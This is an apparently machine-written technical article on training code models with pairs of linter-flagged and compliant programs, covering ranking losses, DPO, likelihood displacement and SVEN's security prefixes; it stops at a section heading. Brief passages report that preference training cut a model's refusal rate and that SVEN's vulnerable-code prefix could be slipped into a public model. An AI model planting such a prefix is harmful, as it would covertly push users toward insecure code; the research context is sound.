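# Training code models on pairs of good and bad programs to reduce linter findings

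## Linters, code models and training pairs

A code-generating language model writes a program from a plain-language description of a task. The program may work but still break rules that professional programmers expect code to follow, for instance by nesting loops too deeply or building a database command in a way that leaves the database open to attack. Training the model on pairs of programs can make such faults rarer. Both programs in a pair solve the same task, but an automatic checker flags one and passes the other. The training makes the model more likely to write the one that passes.

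### What a linter reports

The checker is usually a linter, a program that compares source code with fixed rules without running it. Python alone has dozens of linters. *Understanding Python Linters through a Comprehensive and Systematic Empirical Study* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counts 1,551 rules in five popular ones, including 469 in Pylint, the linter that appears most often in research on generated code.

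A finding is one report that a program breaks a rule at a given place. Pylint prints each finding on its own line with the file, the position, a code such as C0114 and a short message ("Missing module docstring"). The letter in the code gives the category. Pylint's *Tutorial* lists the four categories that matter here and a fifth for crashes of the linter.

| Category | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
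| Error (E) | Probable bug | The program uses a name that it never defines |
| Warning (W) | Python-specific problem | An `except` clause joins two exception types with `or`, which runs but catches only one of them |
| Refactor (R) | Bad "code smell", a sign of poor structure | R1705 and R0912, below |
| Convention (C) | Breach of a coding standard | The file has no opening description |

Rule R1705, "no-else-return", concerns an `else` that does nothing. In this function the `return` in the first branch already ends the call, so the `else` only adds a level of indentation:

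```python
def label(x):
    if x < 0:
        return "negative"
    else:
        return "non-negative"
```

The repair that Pylint's *no-else-return / R1705* recommends is to delete the `else` and move its contents to the left:

```python
def label(x):
    if x < 0:
        return "negative"
    return "non-negative"
```

The two functions behave identically on every input, and no test can tell them apart.

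R0912, "too-many-branches", counts the places where a function forks. The example in Pylint's *too-many-branches / R0912* turns a digit into a word:

```python
def num_to_word(x):
    if x == 0:
        return "zero"
    elif x == 1:
        return "one"
    # ... eight more elif branches, up to "nine"
    else:
        return None
```

That makes eleven branches, and the example sets the limit at ten. The recommended repair replaces the whole chain with a dictionary that maps each digit to its word. The choice of limit is a matter of taste. In Ruff, a rival linter, Astral's *too-many-branches (PLR0912)* allows twelve branches by default and would not flag this function. Deleting only the final `else`, much as R1705 recommends, is a smaller change that also removes the finding by reducing the count to ten, but it makes the function no easier to follow.

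In a similar case from the tutorial, Pylint reports ten findings on a short script that encodes messages with a Caesar cipher, nine of them about variable names. Adding a description at the top of the file and relaxing the naming rule from the command line leaves two findings and raises Pylint's score from 4.74 to 8.95 out of 10, without changing the script's logic. Pylint's developers expect some of this noise and advise teams with old code to start with errors only and leave convention and refactor messages off until later.

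### Tests, structure and security

A program can pass its tests, follow rules of style and structure, or resist attack without doing the other two, so each property needs its own measurement.

*Enhancing the Non-Functional Quality Compliance of LLM-Generated Code* (Lu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that DeepSeek-Coder wrote to count evenly spaced triples of the letters A, B and C in a string. The program passed every test, but it nested loops and conditions so deeply that Pylint flagged it under R1702, "too-many-nested-blocks".

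For security, developers use a different set of analyzers, such as Bandit for Python, which work like linters but have rules about dangerous patterns instead of style. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) describes a change by the assistant GitHub Copilot that passed a command to the operating system with the setting `shell=True`. If a user's text reaches that command, the user can add commands of their own. The code works correctly in ordinary use, so ordinary tests pass. One program can also have several kinds of faults. *Bridging Generation and Training* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows a 22-line web registration page that lets users inject commands into its database queries, calls a library function that newer versions of the library lack, and doesn't handle database errors.

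Pylint's error category overlaps with what tests catch. In another of Liu and colleagues' cases, Copilot replaced a number with a named constant but never defined the constant. A linter can detect this without running the code, and a test that reaches the undefined name will crash. Analyzers also raise false alarms and disagree with one another, so a clean report is weaker evidence than it looks.

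For correctness the usual measure is pass@k, the share of tasks for which at least one of k generated programs passes all tests. Researchers normally draw more than k programs per task and compute the chance that a random k of them would include a success. If c of n programs pass, that chance is

$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}.$$

If three of ten programs pass, pass@1 is 0.30 and pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or about 0.92. The benchmark score is the average over all tasks, and it depends heavily on how thorough the tests are. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026), a review of 628 studies, cites an extension of the HumanEval benchmark with eighty times as many tests, which cut pass@k by as much as 19.3–28.9%.

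### How common findings are in generated code

Huang, Mahmud and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Functional Correctness*, ran Pylint and SonarQube, a commercial analyzer, on 65,663 Python programs by 73 models. The programs were answers to contest problems from the benchmark LiveCodeBench. Among those that passed all their tests, Pylint's findings per program looked like this for three of the models, all from 2025:

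| Model | Easy problems | Hard problems |
|---|---|---|
| o3 (High) | 6.41 | 9.71 |
| Claude Opus 4 (Thinking) | 5.70 | 12.36 |
| OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B | 16.00 | 59.42 |

These are averages, so they do not give the share of programs with at least one finding. Much of the rise from easy to hard problems comes from longer programs. o3's findings per hundred lines of code fall from 52 on easy problems to 27 on hard ones.

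The type of finding matters more than the number. Of o3's 6.41 findings per easy program, 5.81 are convention findings and only 0.06 are errors. Yang and colleagues studied how 3,094 projects configure their linters and found that the rules developers switch off are mostly style conventions. So a large share of the findings are of the type working programmers care about least, and a method can greatly reduce them without changing anything a maintainer would notice. Refactor findings are fewer (0.47 per easy program for o3, 1.27 per hard one) but probably a better target.

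Huang and colleagues found that stronger models tended to have more convention and refactor findings on these tasks because their programs were longer. On HumanEval, which has simpler problems, stronger models tended to have fewer.

Liu and colleagues are a better source than the contest answers for software that people maintain. They collected 302,600 commits (saved changes to a project) in which an AI assistant had left its name, from more than 6,000 public repositories, and ran analyzers on the code before and after each one. Depending on the assistant, 7.5% to 14.8% of commits added at least one new issue. Code smells made up 89.3% of the 484,366 issues, and 22.7% of the issues that the researchers tracked were still in the latest version of the project. These rates look much lower than the contest figures, but they are measured differently. Liu and colleagues counted only new issues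 on lines that the commit had changed, and they did not restrict the sample to code that passes tests.

Security findings are rare in the contest data, where a program reads some numbers and prints an answer. Security flaws are more common in programs that have something to attack. Kadam cites BaxBench, a benchmark of web back ends, in which exploits succeeded against around half of each model's *correct* programs. In Kadam's own runs on thirteen current models, security improved with general capability, but the leading coding agents still wrote working but insecure code on about four in ten tasks from SusVibes, a benchmark that uses real repositories.

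Older figures that still circulate describe models that are long out of date, so they are best read as history. The most quoted comes from an early study of ChatGPT. Lu and colleagues report it as style and maintainability problems in 53% of Java and 37% of Python programs, and Kadam reports it as 1,930 of 4,066 solutions. *Investigating The Smells of LLM-generated Code* (Ghosh Paul, Zhu and Bayley, 2025) found 63.34% more code smells in Java programs by Gemini Pro, ChatGPT, Codex and Falcon than in reference solutions by textbook authors and professionals.

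### How a model scores a whole program

A language model writes a program one token at a time. A token is a short piece of text, such as `return` or a bracket. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, based on the task and the text written so far. The software running the model picks one token and appends it to the text, and then the step repeats.

The same probabilities give a score to any finished program, including one that somebody else wrote. Take a program fragment of three tokens: `return`, `x`, and a marker for the end. Suppose the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, each computed with the earlier tokens already in place. The probability of the whole fragment is the product, 0.36. For a program of several hundred tokens such a product becomes too small to handle comfortably, so researchers add logarithms instead:

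$$\ln 0.5 + \ln 0.8 + \ln 0.9 = -0.693 - 0.223 - 0.105 \approx -1.02$$

This sum is the log-likelihood. It is never above zero, and a value closer to zero means that the model is more likely to write the program. If training raises the first token's probability from 0.5 to 0.7 and leaves the others unchanged, the program's log-likelihood rises by ln(0.7/0.5), about 0.34, to −0.69. Length also affects the log-likelihood, because each further token adds a term that is zero or negative. The version of `label` without the `else` has fewer tokens, which tends to make its log-likelihood slightly higher, while a repair that adds lines tends to lower it.

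### Fine-tuning, and what a pair adds

The simplest way to change a model's behavior is supervised fine-tuning, which trains it to imitate good examples. *Code Comparison Tuning for Code Large Language Models* (2024) gives the usual loss, the negative log-likelihood of the example divided by its number of tokens. For the three-token fragment, the loss is 1.02/3, or 0.34. Training adjusts the model's parameters, its internal numbers, to reduce the loss.

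Large models have billions of parameters, and adjusting all of them takes a lot of computation. Two shortcuts recur in the experiments on code quality. The first is a learned prefix, a short run of artificial tokens placed before the input at every layer of the network. These tokens are made of trainable numbers instead of words, and the model's own parameters stay fixed during training. *Exploring and Evaluating Personalized Models for Code Generation* (2022) added a 200-token prefix to a model with 406 million parameters. The prefix contained about 10 million trainable numbers, 2.4% of the combined total.

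Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, also freezes the original parameters, but it adds a correction to the network's matrices (large tables of numbers). It trains far fewer numbers because each correction is the product of two thin matrices. A matrix with 4,096 rows and columns holds 16.8 million numbers. A rank-8 correction to it needs one matrix of 4,096 by 8 and another of 8 by 4,096, which together hold 65,536 numbers, or 0.4% as many. After training, developers can add the correction into the original matrix, so the model runs as fast as before. A prefix stays separate, so developers can swap it for another.

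Both shortcuts determine which numbers training may change, but not what the model learns from. In supervised fine-tuning on clean code, the loss rewards the model equally for every token in the clean version of `label`, though nearly all of those tokens also appear in the flagged version. Because the probabilities at each step must sum to one, learning to write `return` after the first branch makes `else` less likely, but it makes every other token less likely too. Nothing in the data marks `else` as the mistake. Lu and colleagues make this lack of contrast their main objection to fine-tuning on good code alone.

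A training pair consists of a task and two programs for it: the compliant program, which the analyzer passes or scores higher, and the violating program, which it flags or scores lower. The two versions of `label` are such a pair. Their tokens are identical through the first branch's return statement, after which the model must predict `else` for one version and `return` for the other. A ranking loss or direct preference optimization (DPO) then trains the model on the difference between the two programs' log-likelihoods rather than on one program alone.

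Pushing on that difference can disturb the model elsewhere, and many of the experiments add a KL penalty (after the statisticians Kullback and Leibler) to hold it in place. The penalty compares the trained model's next-token probabilities with those of the original. Suppose the original gave `else` 0.6 and `return` 0.4 at some position, and the trained model gives them 0.2 and 0.8. In one common form the penalty there is

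$$0.2 \ln\frac{0.2}{0.6} + 0.8 \ln\frac{0.8}{0.4} \approx 0.33,$$

and it would be zero if nothing had moved. In this position, of course, the move is the whole purpose of the training. Lu and colleagues therefore use the penalty to keep the model close to the original in the parts of a program that have nothing to do with the finding.

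## One pair of functions under a ranking loss and under DPO

Let x⁺ be the version of `label` without the `else`, x⁻ the version with it, and s(x) the log-likelihood that a model gives to a program. The margin is s(x⁺) − s(x⁻), and the ranking loss depends on nothing else:

$$L_{\text{rank}} = -\ln \sigma\big(s(x^+) - s(x^-)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The sigmoid function σ maps any number to the range between 0 and 1. At a margin of zero, the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. The loss approaches zero as the compliant program becomes much more likely than the violating one, and grows almost one for one with the gap when the violating program is much more likely. Lu and colleagues train with this loss but give extra weight to tokens in the edited lines.

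DPO, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced in 2023, adds a constant β and a reference model, which is a frozen copy of the model from before preference training.

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\ln \sigma\Big(\beta\big[\,(s(x^+) - s(x^-)) - (s_{\text{ref}}(x^+) - s_{\text{ref}}(x^-))\,\big]\Big)$$

Most papers write the formula as a difference between two "rewards", each of which is β times the change in one program's log-likelihood since training began. *Rethinking DPO* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) regroups the terms as above, which makes the relation to the ranking loss easy to see. DPO becomes the ranking loss when β is 1 and the reference margin is zero. *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (Yuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) lists ten such losses. The one closest to the ranking loss is contrastive preference optimization, which is DPO without the reference margin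 and with an extra term for imitating the preferred answer.

### How hard each loss pushes on a pair

Setting the reference margin to zero amounts to assuming that the original model found both programs equally likely. That assumption is usually false, and it changes which pairs get the most attention. The strength of an update is the slope of the loss with respect to the margin. For the ranking loss the slope has size σ(−margin). For DPO it is β times the sigmoid of −β times the distance that the margin has moved from the reference. At the first training step, with β = 0.1, three pairs would get these weights:

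| Starting margin | Ranking loss | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| −2 (model prefers the violating program) | 0.88 | 0.05 |
| 0 (no preference) | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| +3 (model already prefers the compliant program) | 0.05 | 0.05 |

DPO's numbers are lower in the first two rows, but developers can compensate by raising the learning rate, so the relative weights matter more. At the start of training, the ranking loss puts most of its weight on the pairs that the model gets wrong and very little on those it gets right, while DPO weights all pairs equally.

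The weight on a pair also falls at different rates under the two losses. Under the ranking loss, it falls to 0.25 once the compliant program is three times as likely as the violating one. Under DPO with β = 0.1, it does not fall to half its initial value until the margin has grown by 11, which changes the ratio of the two probabilities by a factor of about 59,000. With a small β, DPO therefore keeps widening the margin long after the model has learned the preference.

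Neither loss can detect a mislabeled pair. If the linter raised a false alarm and the "repair" made the program worse, a model that favors the original program has a low margin on that pair, so the ranking loss makes a large update. *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) describes a similar problem in DPO, whose updates grow when the margin falls below the reference model's. It proposes shrinking the updates on pairs that a separate uncertainty score marks as doubtful.

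### A lower loss and a less likely program

This example uses invented log-likelihoods for the two versions of `label`. The model initially tends to write the `else`, strongly enough that the version with it has the higher log-likelihood even though the compliant version has the advantage of being shorter.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant program, s(x⁺) | −20 | −21 |
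| Violating program, s(x⁻) | −18 | −22 |
| Margin | −2 | +1 |
| Ranking loss | 2.13 | 0.31 |
| DPO loss, β = 0.1 | 0.69 | 0.55 |

Both losses fall, and the ranking reverses. The violating program was 7.4 times as likely as the compliant one, and the compliant one is now 2.7 times as likely as the violating one. But the compliant program has also become less likely. Its log-likelihood fell by 1, so its probability is 37% of what it was, while the violating program's probability fell to about 2% of its old value.

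*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls this likelihood displacement, which it defines as a drop in the average log-likelihood of the preferred answers while training lowers the loss. Probabilities must sum to one, so the probability that the two programs lose goes to other programs. If it goes to a one-line conditional expression that returns the same strings, Razin and colleagues would call the displacement benign. It could also go to a tidy function that wrongly returns "positive" for zero. Pylint would pass that function too, and only the tests would catch the error.

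In Razin and colleagues' experiments, the displaced probability sometimes went to the opposite of the preferred answer. They trained the small model OLMo-1B to prefer "No" over "Never" as a one-word reply. The probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest, on average over ten runs, while the probability of "Yes" rose. They also trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, using pairs in which both answers were usually refusals. Its refusal rate on the training prompts dropped from 74.4% to 33.4%. These cases are extreme, and Razin and colleagues think displacement is often harmless in general instruction training, since DPO often improves benchmark scores.

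The logarithm is part of the cause. Cutting the violating program's probability from 0.02 to 0.01 widens the margin as much as doubling the compliant program's from 0.4 to 0.8, but moves far less probability. Cho and colleagues point out that lowering the rejected answer's probability can bring the DPO loss close to its minimum, whatever happens to the preferred answer. The same is true of the ranking loss.

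The rest of the cause is that both programs depend on the same parameters. For each program there is a gradient, the direction of parameter change that raises its log-likelihood fastest. A step on either loss moves the parameters along the compliant program's gradient minus the violating program's. Yuan and colleagues show that, for a small step, the compliant program's log-likelihood changes in proportion to

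$$\|g^+\|^2 - g^+ \cdot g^-$$

where g⁺ and g⁻ are the two gradients. The compliant program gains only if its own squared gradient is larger than the overlap between the two.

A model with two parameters can show the effect. Suppose the log-likelihood gradients are g⁺ = (2, 1) for the compliant program and g⁻ = (3, 2) for the violating one. They point in nearly the same direction, as expected for two nearly identical programs. The training step moves the parameters along g⁺ − g⁻ = (−1, −1). The compliant program's log-likelihood falls by 3 times the step size and the violating program's by 5 times, so the margin grows by 2 times the step size while both programs become less likely.

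### The language-modeling term

An obvious fix is to add a supervised loss on the compliant program, −s(x⁺), which penalizes any fall in its log-likelihood. Lu and colleagues say they include such a term to keep the model close to ordinary code generation, but it also works against displacement. In the two-parameter example, adding the term with 0.6 times the weight of the ranking loss changes the step to 1.6 × (2, 1) − (3, 2), or (0.2, −0.4). The compliant program's log-likelihood now holds steady, and the violating program's still falls slightly.

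But if the weight exceeds 0.625 in this example, the violating program also becomes more likely, because the two programs are so similar that raising the probability of one raises the other's. Yuan and colleagues show that, in general, giving the preferred answer's term more weight makes it easier for that answer's probability to rise but harder for the rejected answer's to fall. The more similar the two answers' gradients are, the narrower the range of weights that achieves both.

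The scale of the other loss also matters. In the table above, the language-modeling term rises by 1 as the compliant program's log-probability falls from −20 to −21. The ranking loss falls by 1.81, so with equal weights the combined loss still improves, and displacement of this size remains possible. The DPO loss with β = 0.1 falls by only 0.14, so the language-modeling term easily prevents this displacement. Cho and colleagues see a danger in that imbalance, because with β = 0.1 and a weight of 1, the language-modeling term pushes on the preferred answer at least ten times as hard as the preference loss does. Its share grows during training as the preference loss fades, which makes the method close to ordinary fine-tuning on good examples. When they mapped the loss for one pair at four weights, DPO's problem remained at 0.01 and 0.1, the loss behaved well at 1, and the model moved far from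 the reference at 10.

On real models, adding an explicit term for the preferred answer usually raises that answer's log-likelihood. Yuan and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on pairs of summaries. The log-likelihoods of preferred and rejected summaries tended to fall together under plain DPO, but that of the preferred summaries rose consistently under the losses with the added term.

### Which tokens carry the signal

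The two versions of `label` are the same text up to the end of the first branch, so the model computes the same probabilities for those tokens in both. Under DPO, their terms enter the margin once with a plus and once with a minus, so they cancel exactly in the loss and its gradient, however many opening tokens the pair shares. Lu and colleagues criticize DPO for treating all tokens equally, which may "dilute" the signal when only a few tokens relate to the finding. That criticism is wrong for the tokens before the first difference.

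The tokens after the first difference do not cancel. Both versions go on to `return "non-negative"`, but in one of them the model reads these words after an `else:` and in the other it doesn't, so the probabilities differ. The totals from the example could break down like this (again with invented numbers):

| Part of the program | Compliant, before → after | Violating, before → after |
|---|---|---|
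| Shared opening | −15.00 → −15.00 | −15.00 → −15.00 |
| The deciding token, `return` or `else` | −2.20 → −1.20 | −0.13 → −0.39 |
| Everything after it | −2.80 → −4.80 | −2.87 → −6.61 |
| Total | −20 → −21 | −18 → −22 |

At the deciding token, the probability of `return` has risen from 0.11 to 0.30, as the pair was meant to teach, but `else` still has a probability of 0.68. More than half of the improvement in the margin comes from the last part, where the model has become worse at finishing both programs, especially the violating one. When this model writes the function itself, it will still choose `else` about two times in three. It may then continue with something other than "non-negative", but Pylint will still report R1705. Dilution is therefore a real risk, but its cause is narrower than the complaint suggests. The loss can improve on tokens that come too late to affect whether the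 finding occurs.

Yuan and colleagues derive the same pattern for two answers that differ in one token in the middle. In a simplified model that adjusts the probabilities at each position directly, one step of DPO leaves the probabilities of the earlier tokens unchanged, raises that of the preferred token where the answers differ, and lowers those of the shared tokens after it. The longer the shared ending, the more probability the preferred answer loses. They checked this by training GPT-2 small to label the sentiment of tweets. When the answers were the single words "Positive" and "Negative", the preferred answer gained probability. When both answers continued with "sentiment", it lost some, and with "sentiment based on my judgement" it lost more. The gradients of the identical words in the two answers were strongly aligned, while those of "positive" and "negative" pointed in opposing directions.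 The results don't fully match the theory, since under the small-step formula the preferred answers with the longer endings should still have gained probability.

In a full network, even the opening tokens' probabilities can change, because they depend on the same parameters as the other tokens, although they contribute nothing to the gradient. *Stochastic Pruning of the DPO Computation Graph* (2026) derives the changes token by token. To first order, each step on a pair increases its margin, but any token of the preferred answer becomes less likely if its own gradient points against the step. Training on batches of pairs with a standard optimizer alters these changes further, so the formulas are more useful for explaining possible changes than for predicting actual ones.

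For linter repairs, the position of the edit therefore matters as much as its size. The R1705 repair in `label` comes near the end of a short function, so only a few tokens follow it. When a repair renames a variable in the first line, the rest of the function follows it. One response is to give edited tokens extra weight, as Lu and colleagues do. Security researchers have gone further and used a token mask to exclude the shared tokens from the preference loss.

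### Repairs that change the length

The log-likelihood is a sum over tokens, so a repair that adds text starts at a disadvantage. Suppose a linter requires a docstring, a short description at the top of a function, and the repair adds one that is eight tokens long. If the model gives each token a probability of 0.6, the docstring adds 8 × ln 0.6, or about −4.1, to the log-likelihood. Before training, the compliant program is therefore about sixty times less likely than the violating one, even if the model has no tendency to omit docstrings and is only uncertain about the wording.

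The ranking loss treats the −4.1 as a strong wrong preference and gives the pair a weight of 0.98. In a mixed dataset, repairs that add text therefore get more weight early in training than repairs that delete it. DPO subtracts the reference margin, which contains the same −4.1, so every pair starts with the same weight. This is the clearest practical advantage of keeping the reference model.

Another fix is to divide each log-likelihood by the number of tokens, as SimPO does. If the violating program has 40 tokens and a log-likelihood of −18, its average is −0.45 per token. The compliant program with the docstring has 48 tokens and a log-likelihood of −22.1, so its average is −0.46, and the gap almost disappears. Lu and colleagues tried a length-normalized version of their ranking loss in preliminary experiments, but it performed worse overall than the plain sum. There was probably little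 length difference to correct in their data, since 63.0% of their repairs changed fewer than 10% of the tokens and 82.8% fewer than 20%. Normalizing also does not prevent displacement. In Yuan and colleagues' runs with SimPO, the average log-likelihoods of preferred and rejected summaries still fell together.

Displacement is also related to length. In the pairs that Razin and colleagues found most prone to it, the rejected answer was often longer than the preferred one. If that pattern holds here, the R1705 pair is at more risk than the docstring pair, because its violating version is the longer one.

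### The dispute over near-identical pairs

Pairs made by repairing one finding are nearly identical, and researchers disagree about whether that is a strength or a weakness. Pal, Karkhanis and colleagues (2024) warned that it can be a weakness. As Yuan and colleagues report it, Pal's team saw the log-likelihood of preferred answers fall under DPO when the two answers had a small edit distance, which is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into the other. The team attributes the fall to the effect illustrated above, in which the shared tokens after the difference lose probability.

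Razin and colleagues dispute that edit distance is the right measure. Their "No" and "Never" answers were single words with no later tokens, and displacement still occurred. Yuan and colleagues predict that a one-word preferred answer gains probability, but they assume that only the network's last layer is trained. Razin and colleagues also allow the network's internal representations to change, and in their analysis the similarity between the two words is enough to lower the preferred word's probability.

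They propose a different score, the centered hidden embedding similarity or CHES. A hidden embedding is the list of numbers that a network computes to represent the text so far. With H⁺ and H⁻ for the sums of these lists over all positions in the preferred and the rejected answer, the score is

$$\text{CHES} = H^+ \cdot H^- - \|H^+\|^2$$

and a higher value means more similar answers. To test it, they sorted the chat dataset UltraFeedback by CHES, cut out groups of 512 pairs at five points from lowest to highest, and trained models on each group separately. The higher the score of a group, the more its preferred answers lost, without exception. When they sorted the same data by edit distance, the preferred answers gained in almost every group, including most of those with the closest pairs.

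That is good evidence against edit distance as a predictor for chat data, but it is less reassuring for linter pairs than it looks. If two programs are nearly the same, so are H⁺ and H⁻. The two terms of the formula then almost cancel, and the score is close to zero, well above the strongly negative scores of clearly distinct answers. The highest scores belong to pairs with a much longer rejected answer, which also have a large edit distance. This may be why the two measures disagree so much on chat data. On single-finding repairs they mostly agree, and both give reason for caution.

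Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, make the case for close pairs. They reason that a model learns from every difference between two answers, including accidental ones such as tone or layout, so the ideal pair differs a lot in quality and little in anything else. Their score, the distance-calibrated reward margin, puts this into a fraction:

$$\text{DCRM} = \frac{\sigma(r_\Delta) - 0.5}{e_\Delta + p_\Delta + 1}$$

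Here r_Δ is the difference in quality according to a separate scoring model, e_Δ is the edit distance in tokens, and p_Δ is the gap between the two log-likelihoods under the reference model. Across many training sets, the average DCRM correlated at 0.59 with the improvement on AlpacaEval, a chat benchmark. r_Δ alone correlated at 0.43, and e_Δ and p_Δ correlated at −0.51 and −0.55, so closer pairs went with better results. Choosing the pair with the highest DCRM from an existing pool of answers also worked better than the usual method of pairing the best answer with the worst.

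Both sides could be right, because they measured different things. Razin and colleagues tracked the probability of the preferred answers, while Huang and Goyal tracked how a judge rated the trained model's own output, which can improve even as those probabilities fall. In Huang and Goyal's main datasets, the two answers in a pair were on average 370 to 542 tokens apart, whereas the R1705 repair changes only a handful of tokens. Huang and Goyal's argument also requires a clear difference in quality. A repair that closes a security hole meets that requirement, but deleting an `else` improves the code very little, even though the linter's verdict is certain.

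### Remedies

Pal and colleagues' own remedy, DPO-Positive, subtracts a penalty inside the sigmoid whenever the preferred answer falls below its starting probability. In Cho and colleagues' notation, with r(x⁺) for β times the change in the preferred answer's log-likelihood, the loss is

$$-\ln \sigma\big(r(x^+) - r(x^-) - \lambda \max(0, -r(x^+))\big)$$

In the running example, r(x⁺) is −0.1 and r(x⁻) is −0.4. With λ = 5, DPO-Positive changes the number inside the sigmoid from 0.3 to −0.2, which gives a loss of 0.80. This is higher than the 0.69 before training, so the displaced model no longer scores as an improvement. Cho and colleagues object that the minimum is still in the wrong place, because driving the rejected answer's probability to zero minimizes DPO-Positive just as it minimizes DPO.

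Their alternative, Bounded-DPO, replaces the rejected answer's probability in the formula with a mixture of its current and original probabilities. The original part stays fixed, so pushing the current probability toward zero soon does little to reduce the loss. They prove that, for a single pair and as long as every step lowers the loss, the preferred answer keeps at least a set fraction of its starting probability. With an even mixture that fraction is one half, which would rule out the fall to 37% in the example.

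*DPO-Shift* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) makes an even smaller change. It multiplies the rejected answer's reward by a factor slightly below 1, which weakens the push against that answer but also reduces the margin between the two answers. On UltraFeedback, where some pairs are so close that both answers read "Female.", the gradients of the two answers had a positive inner product in 71.4% of test pairs. In those cases, a weaker push against the rejected answer helps the preferred one. In the two-parameter example, the factor would have to drop to 0.625 before the compliant program's probability stopped falling. That is much lower than the values near 1 that *DPO-Shift* recommends, so this change alone may be too weak for nearly identical programs.

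Filtering is the blunter option. Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of their refusal pairs with the lowest CHES scores, adjusted for length. Refusal rates then rose, and by more than they did with a supervised term added to the loss. Beyond about 15% of the data the problem came back. A dataset of linter repairs could hardly survive such a filter, because nearly all of its pairs are similar by design. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment*, also consider filtering wasteful and use the difficult pairs in another way. They make small random changes to the model's output layer, check whether each change raises the preferred answer and lowers the rejected one, and combine the results into an update. This builds both requirements into the test itself, where a margin only checks the difference. *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with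 Penalization* (2026) leaves the pair alone and penalizes a third text, the answer that the reference model would give if it always picked the likeliest token. (Its abbreviation, DPOP, is also in common use for DPO-Positive, a different method.)

Of the remedies, *TAB-PO* (Fodeh, Ma and colleagues, 2026) was tested on the material most like linter pairs. Its models extract information from text into JSON, and many of the rejected outputs differ from the correct ones in a single label. Fodeh and colleagues found that DPO and its variants used a visible part of each update on brackets and field names. TAB-PO adds a supervised term only for tokens in the preferred output that the model gives a probability below 0.87. In the `label` example, the term would apply to `return` at the deciding position and skip the tokens the model already predicts well.

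DPO improved on supervised fine-tuning by 0.25 points of F1, a combined measure of precision and recall, when Llama-3.1 8B labeled messages between patients and clinicians. DPO-Positive gained 0.33 points and TAB-PO gained 3.89. But the threshold has to be chosen carefully. When Fodeh and colleagues lowered it to 0.25 on a 3-billion-parameter model, the score fell from 80.5 to 61.6, far below plain DPO's 74.8.

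## Prefixes trained on paired code: SVEN and comparative prefix-tuning

Training a code model on matched programs, with a mask to separate the edited tokens from the rest, comes from security research. He and Vechev (2023), in *Large Language Models for Code*, used it to make models write code with fewer vulnerabilities. Their method, SVEN, trains a prefix with about 0.1% as many parameters as the model. Comparative prefix-tuning (2025) applies much the same method to Pylint findings but changes what the loss compares.

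### Pairs from real security fixes

Each SVEN pair is one function before and after a developer fixed a vulnerability in it on GitHub. He and Vechev started from three public collections of such fixes, which also contained a lot of unsuitable material. One commit was included because its message contained words like "path" and "fix", but it only renamed a directory. Another fixed a real vulnerability but also restructured some code. A third relied on a function that exists only in the network tool tcpdump, so a model could learn little from it about other programs.

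He and Vechev therefore went through the commits by hand and kept 803 pairs in Python, C and C++. The pairs cover nine types of weakness from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a standard catalogue of security flaws. SQL injection accounts for 204 pairs and integer overflow for only 43. Training on all 15,207 pairs in the collections gave worse results in both security and correctness. In paired training, every difference between the two programs counts as part of the fix, so an unrelated edit probably does more harm than in ordinary training data.

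One of the pairs comes from a web application that turns a user's text into a page. The fix changes a single line:

```python
content = await self.content                      # before
content = markupsafe.escape(await self.content)   # after
```

Before the fix, a user could plant a script in the page. The added function makes any script in the text harmless.

Comparing the two versions gives the token mask, with 1 for changed tokens and 0 for the rest. He and Vechev tried masks at three levels of detail. A program-level mask marks every token, a line-level mask marks each changed line in full, and a character-level mask marks only the changed characters, which in this example are `markupsafe.escape(` and its closing bracket. Character-level masks are the most precise, but here they mark nothing in the vulnerable program because the fix deleted nothing. SVEN therefore uses character-level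 masks for secure programs and line-level masks for vulnerable ones. This mixture worked best in their tests, and program-level masks worked worst.

### Two opposing prefixes

SVEN trains two prefixes together, one for secure code and one for vulnerable code. Let P_c be the probability of a token under the prefix that matches the program's label, P_¬c its probability under the opposite prefix, and m_t the mask. Two loss terms apply to the marked tokens:

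$$L_{\text{LM}} = -\sum_t m_t \ln P_c(x_t), \qquad L_{\text{CT}} = -\sum_t m_t \ln \frac{P_c(x_t)}{P_c(x_t) + P_{\neg c}(x_t)}$$

L_LM is the ordinary language-modeling loss on the changed code. L_CT, the contrastive term, rewards a gap between the two prefixes. A KL penalty keeps each prefix close to the original model on the unmarked tokens. The total loss is a weighted sum of the three terms. For the 2.7-billion-parameter model, He and Vechev gave the contrastive term a weight of 4 and the KL penalty a weight of 1.6. Increasing the contrastive weight reduced correctness, and increasing the KL weight limited the gain in security.

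SVEN's contrastive term closely resembles the ranking loss. The fraction inside its logarithm equals σ(ln P_c − ln P_¬c), so both are the negative log-sigmoid of a difference between log-probabilities. The ranking loss compares two programs under the same model, while SVEN compares two prefixes on the same program. The secure and vulnerable versions of a function therefore never appear together in one term of SVEN's loss.

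The contrastive loss can fall without any change to the secure prefix. Suppose both prefixes give the token `markupsafe` a probability of 0.3, so that the contrastive loss on it is ln 2, or 0.69. If training cuts the probability under the vulnerable prefix to 0.03 and leaves the secure prefix alone, the loss falls to 0.10, but a developer who installs the secure prefix gets the same code as before. He and Vechev keep the imitation term because, on secure code, it falls only when the probability under the secure prefix rises.

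After training, the two prefixes work independently, so a developer can discard either one. The vulnerable prefix is useful for testing how far an attacker could push a model toward unsafe code. He and Vechev point out that someone could also slip it into a public model and redistribute the result.

### More secure programs, but few more that work

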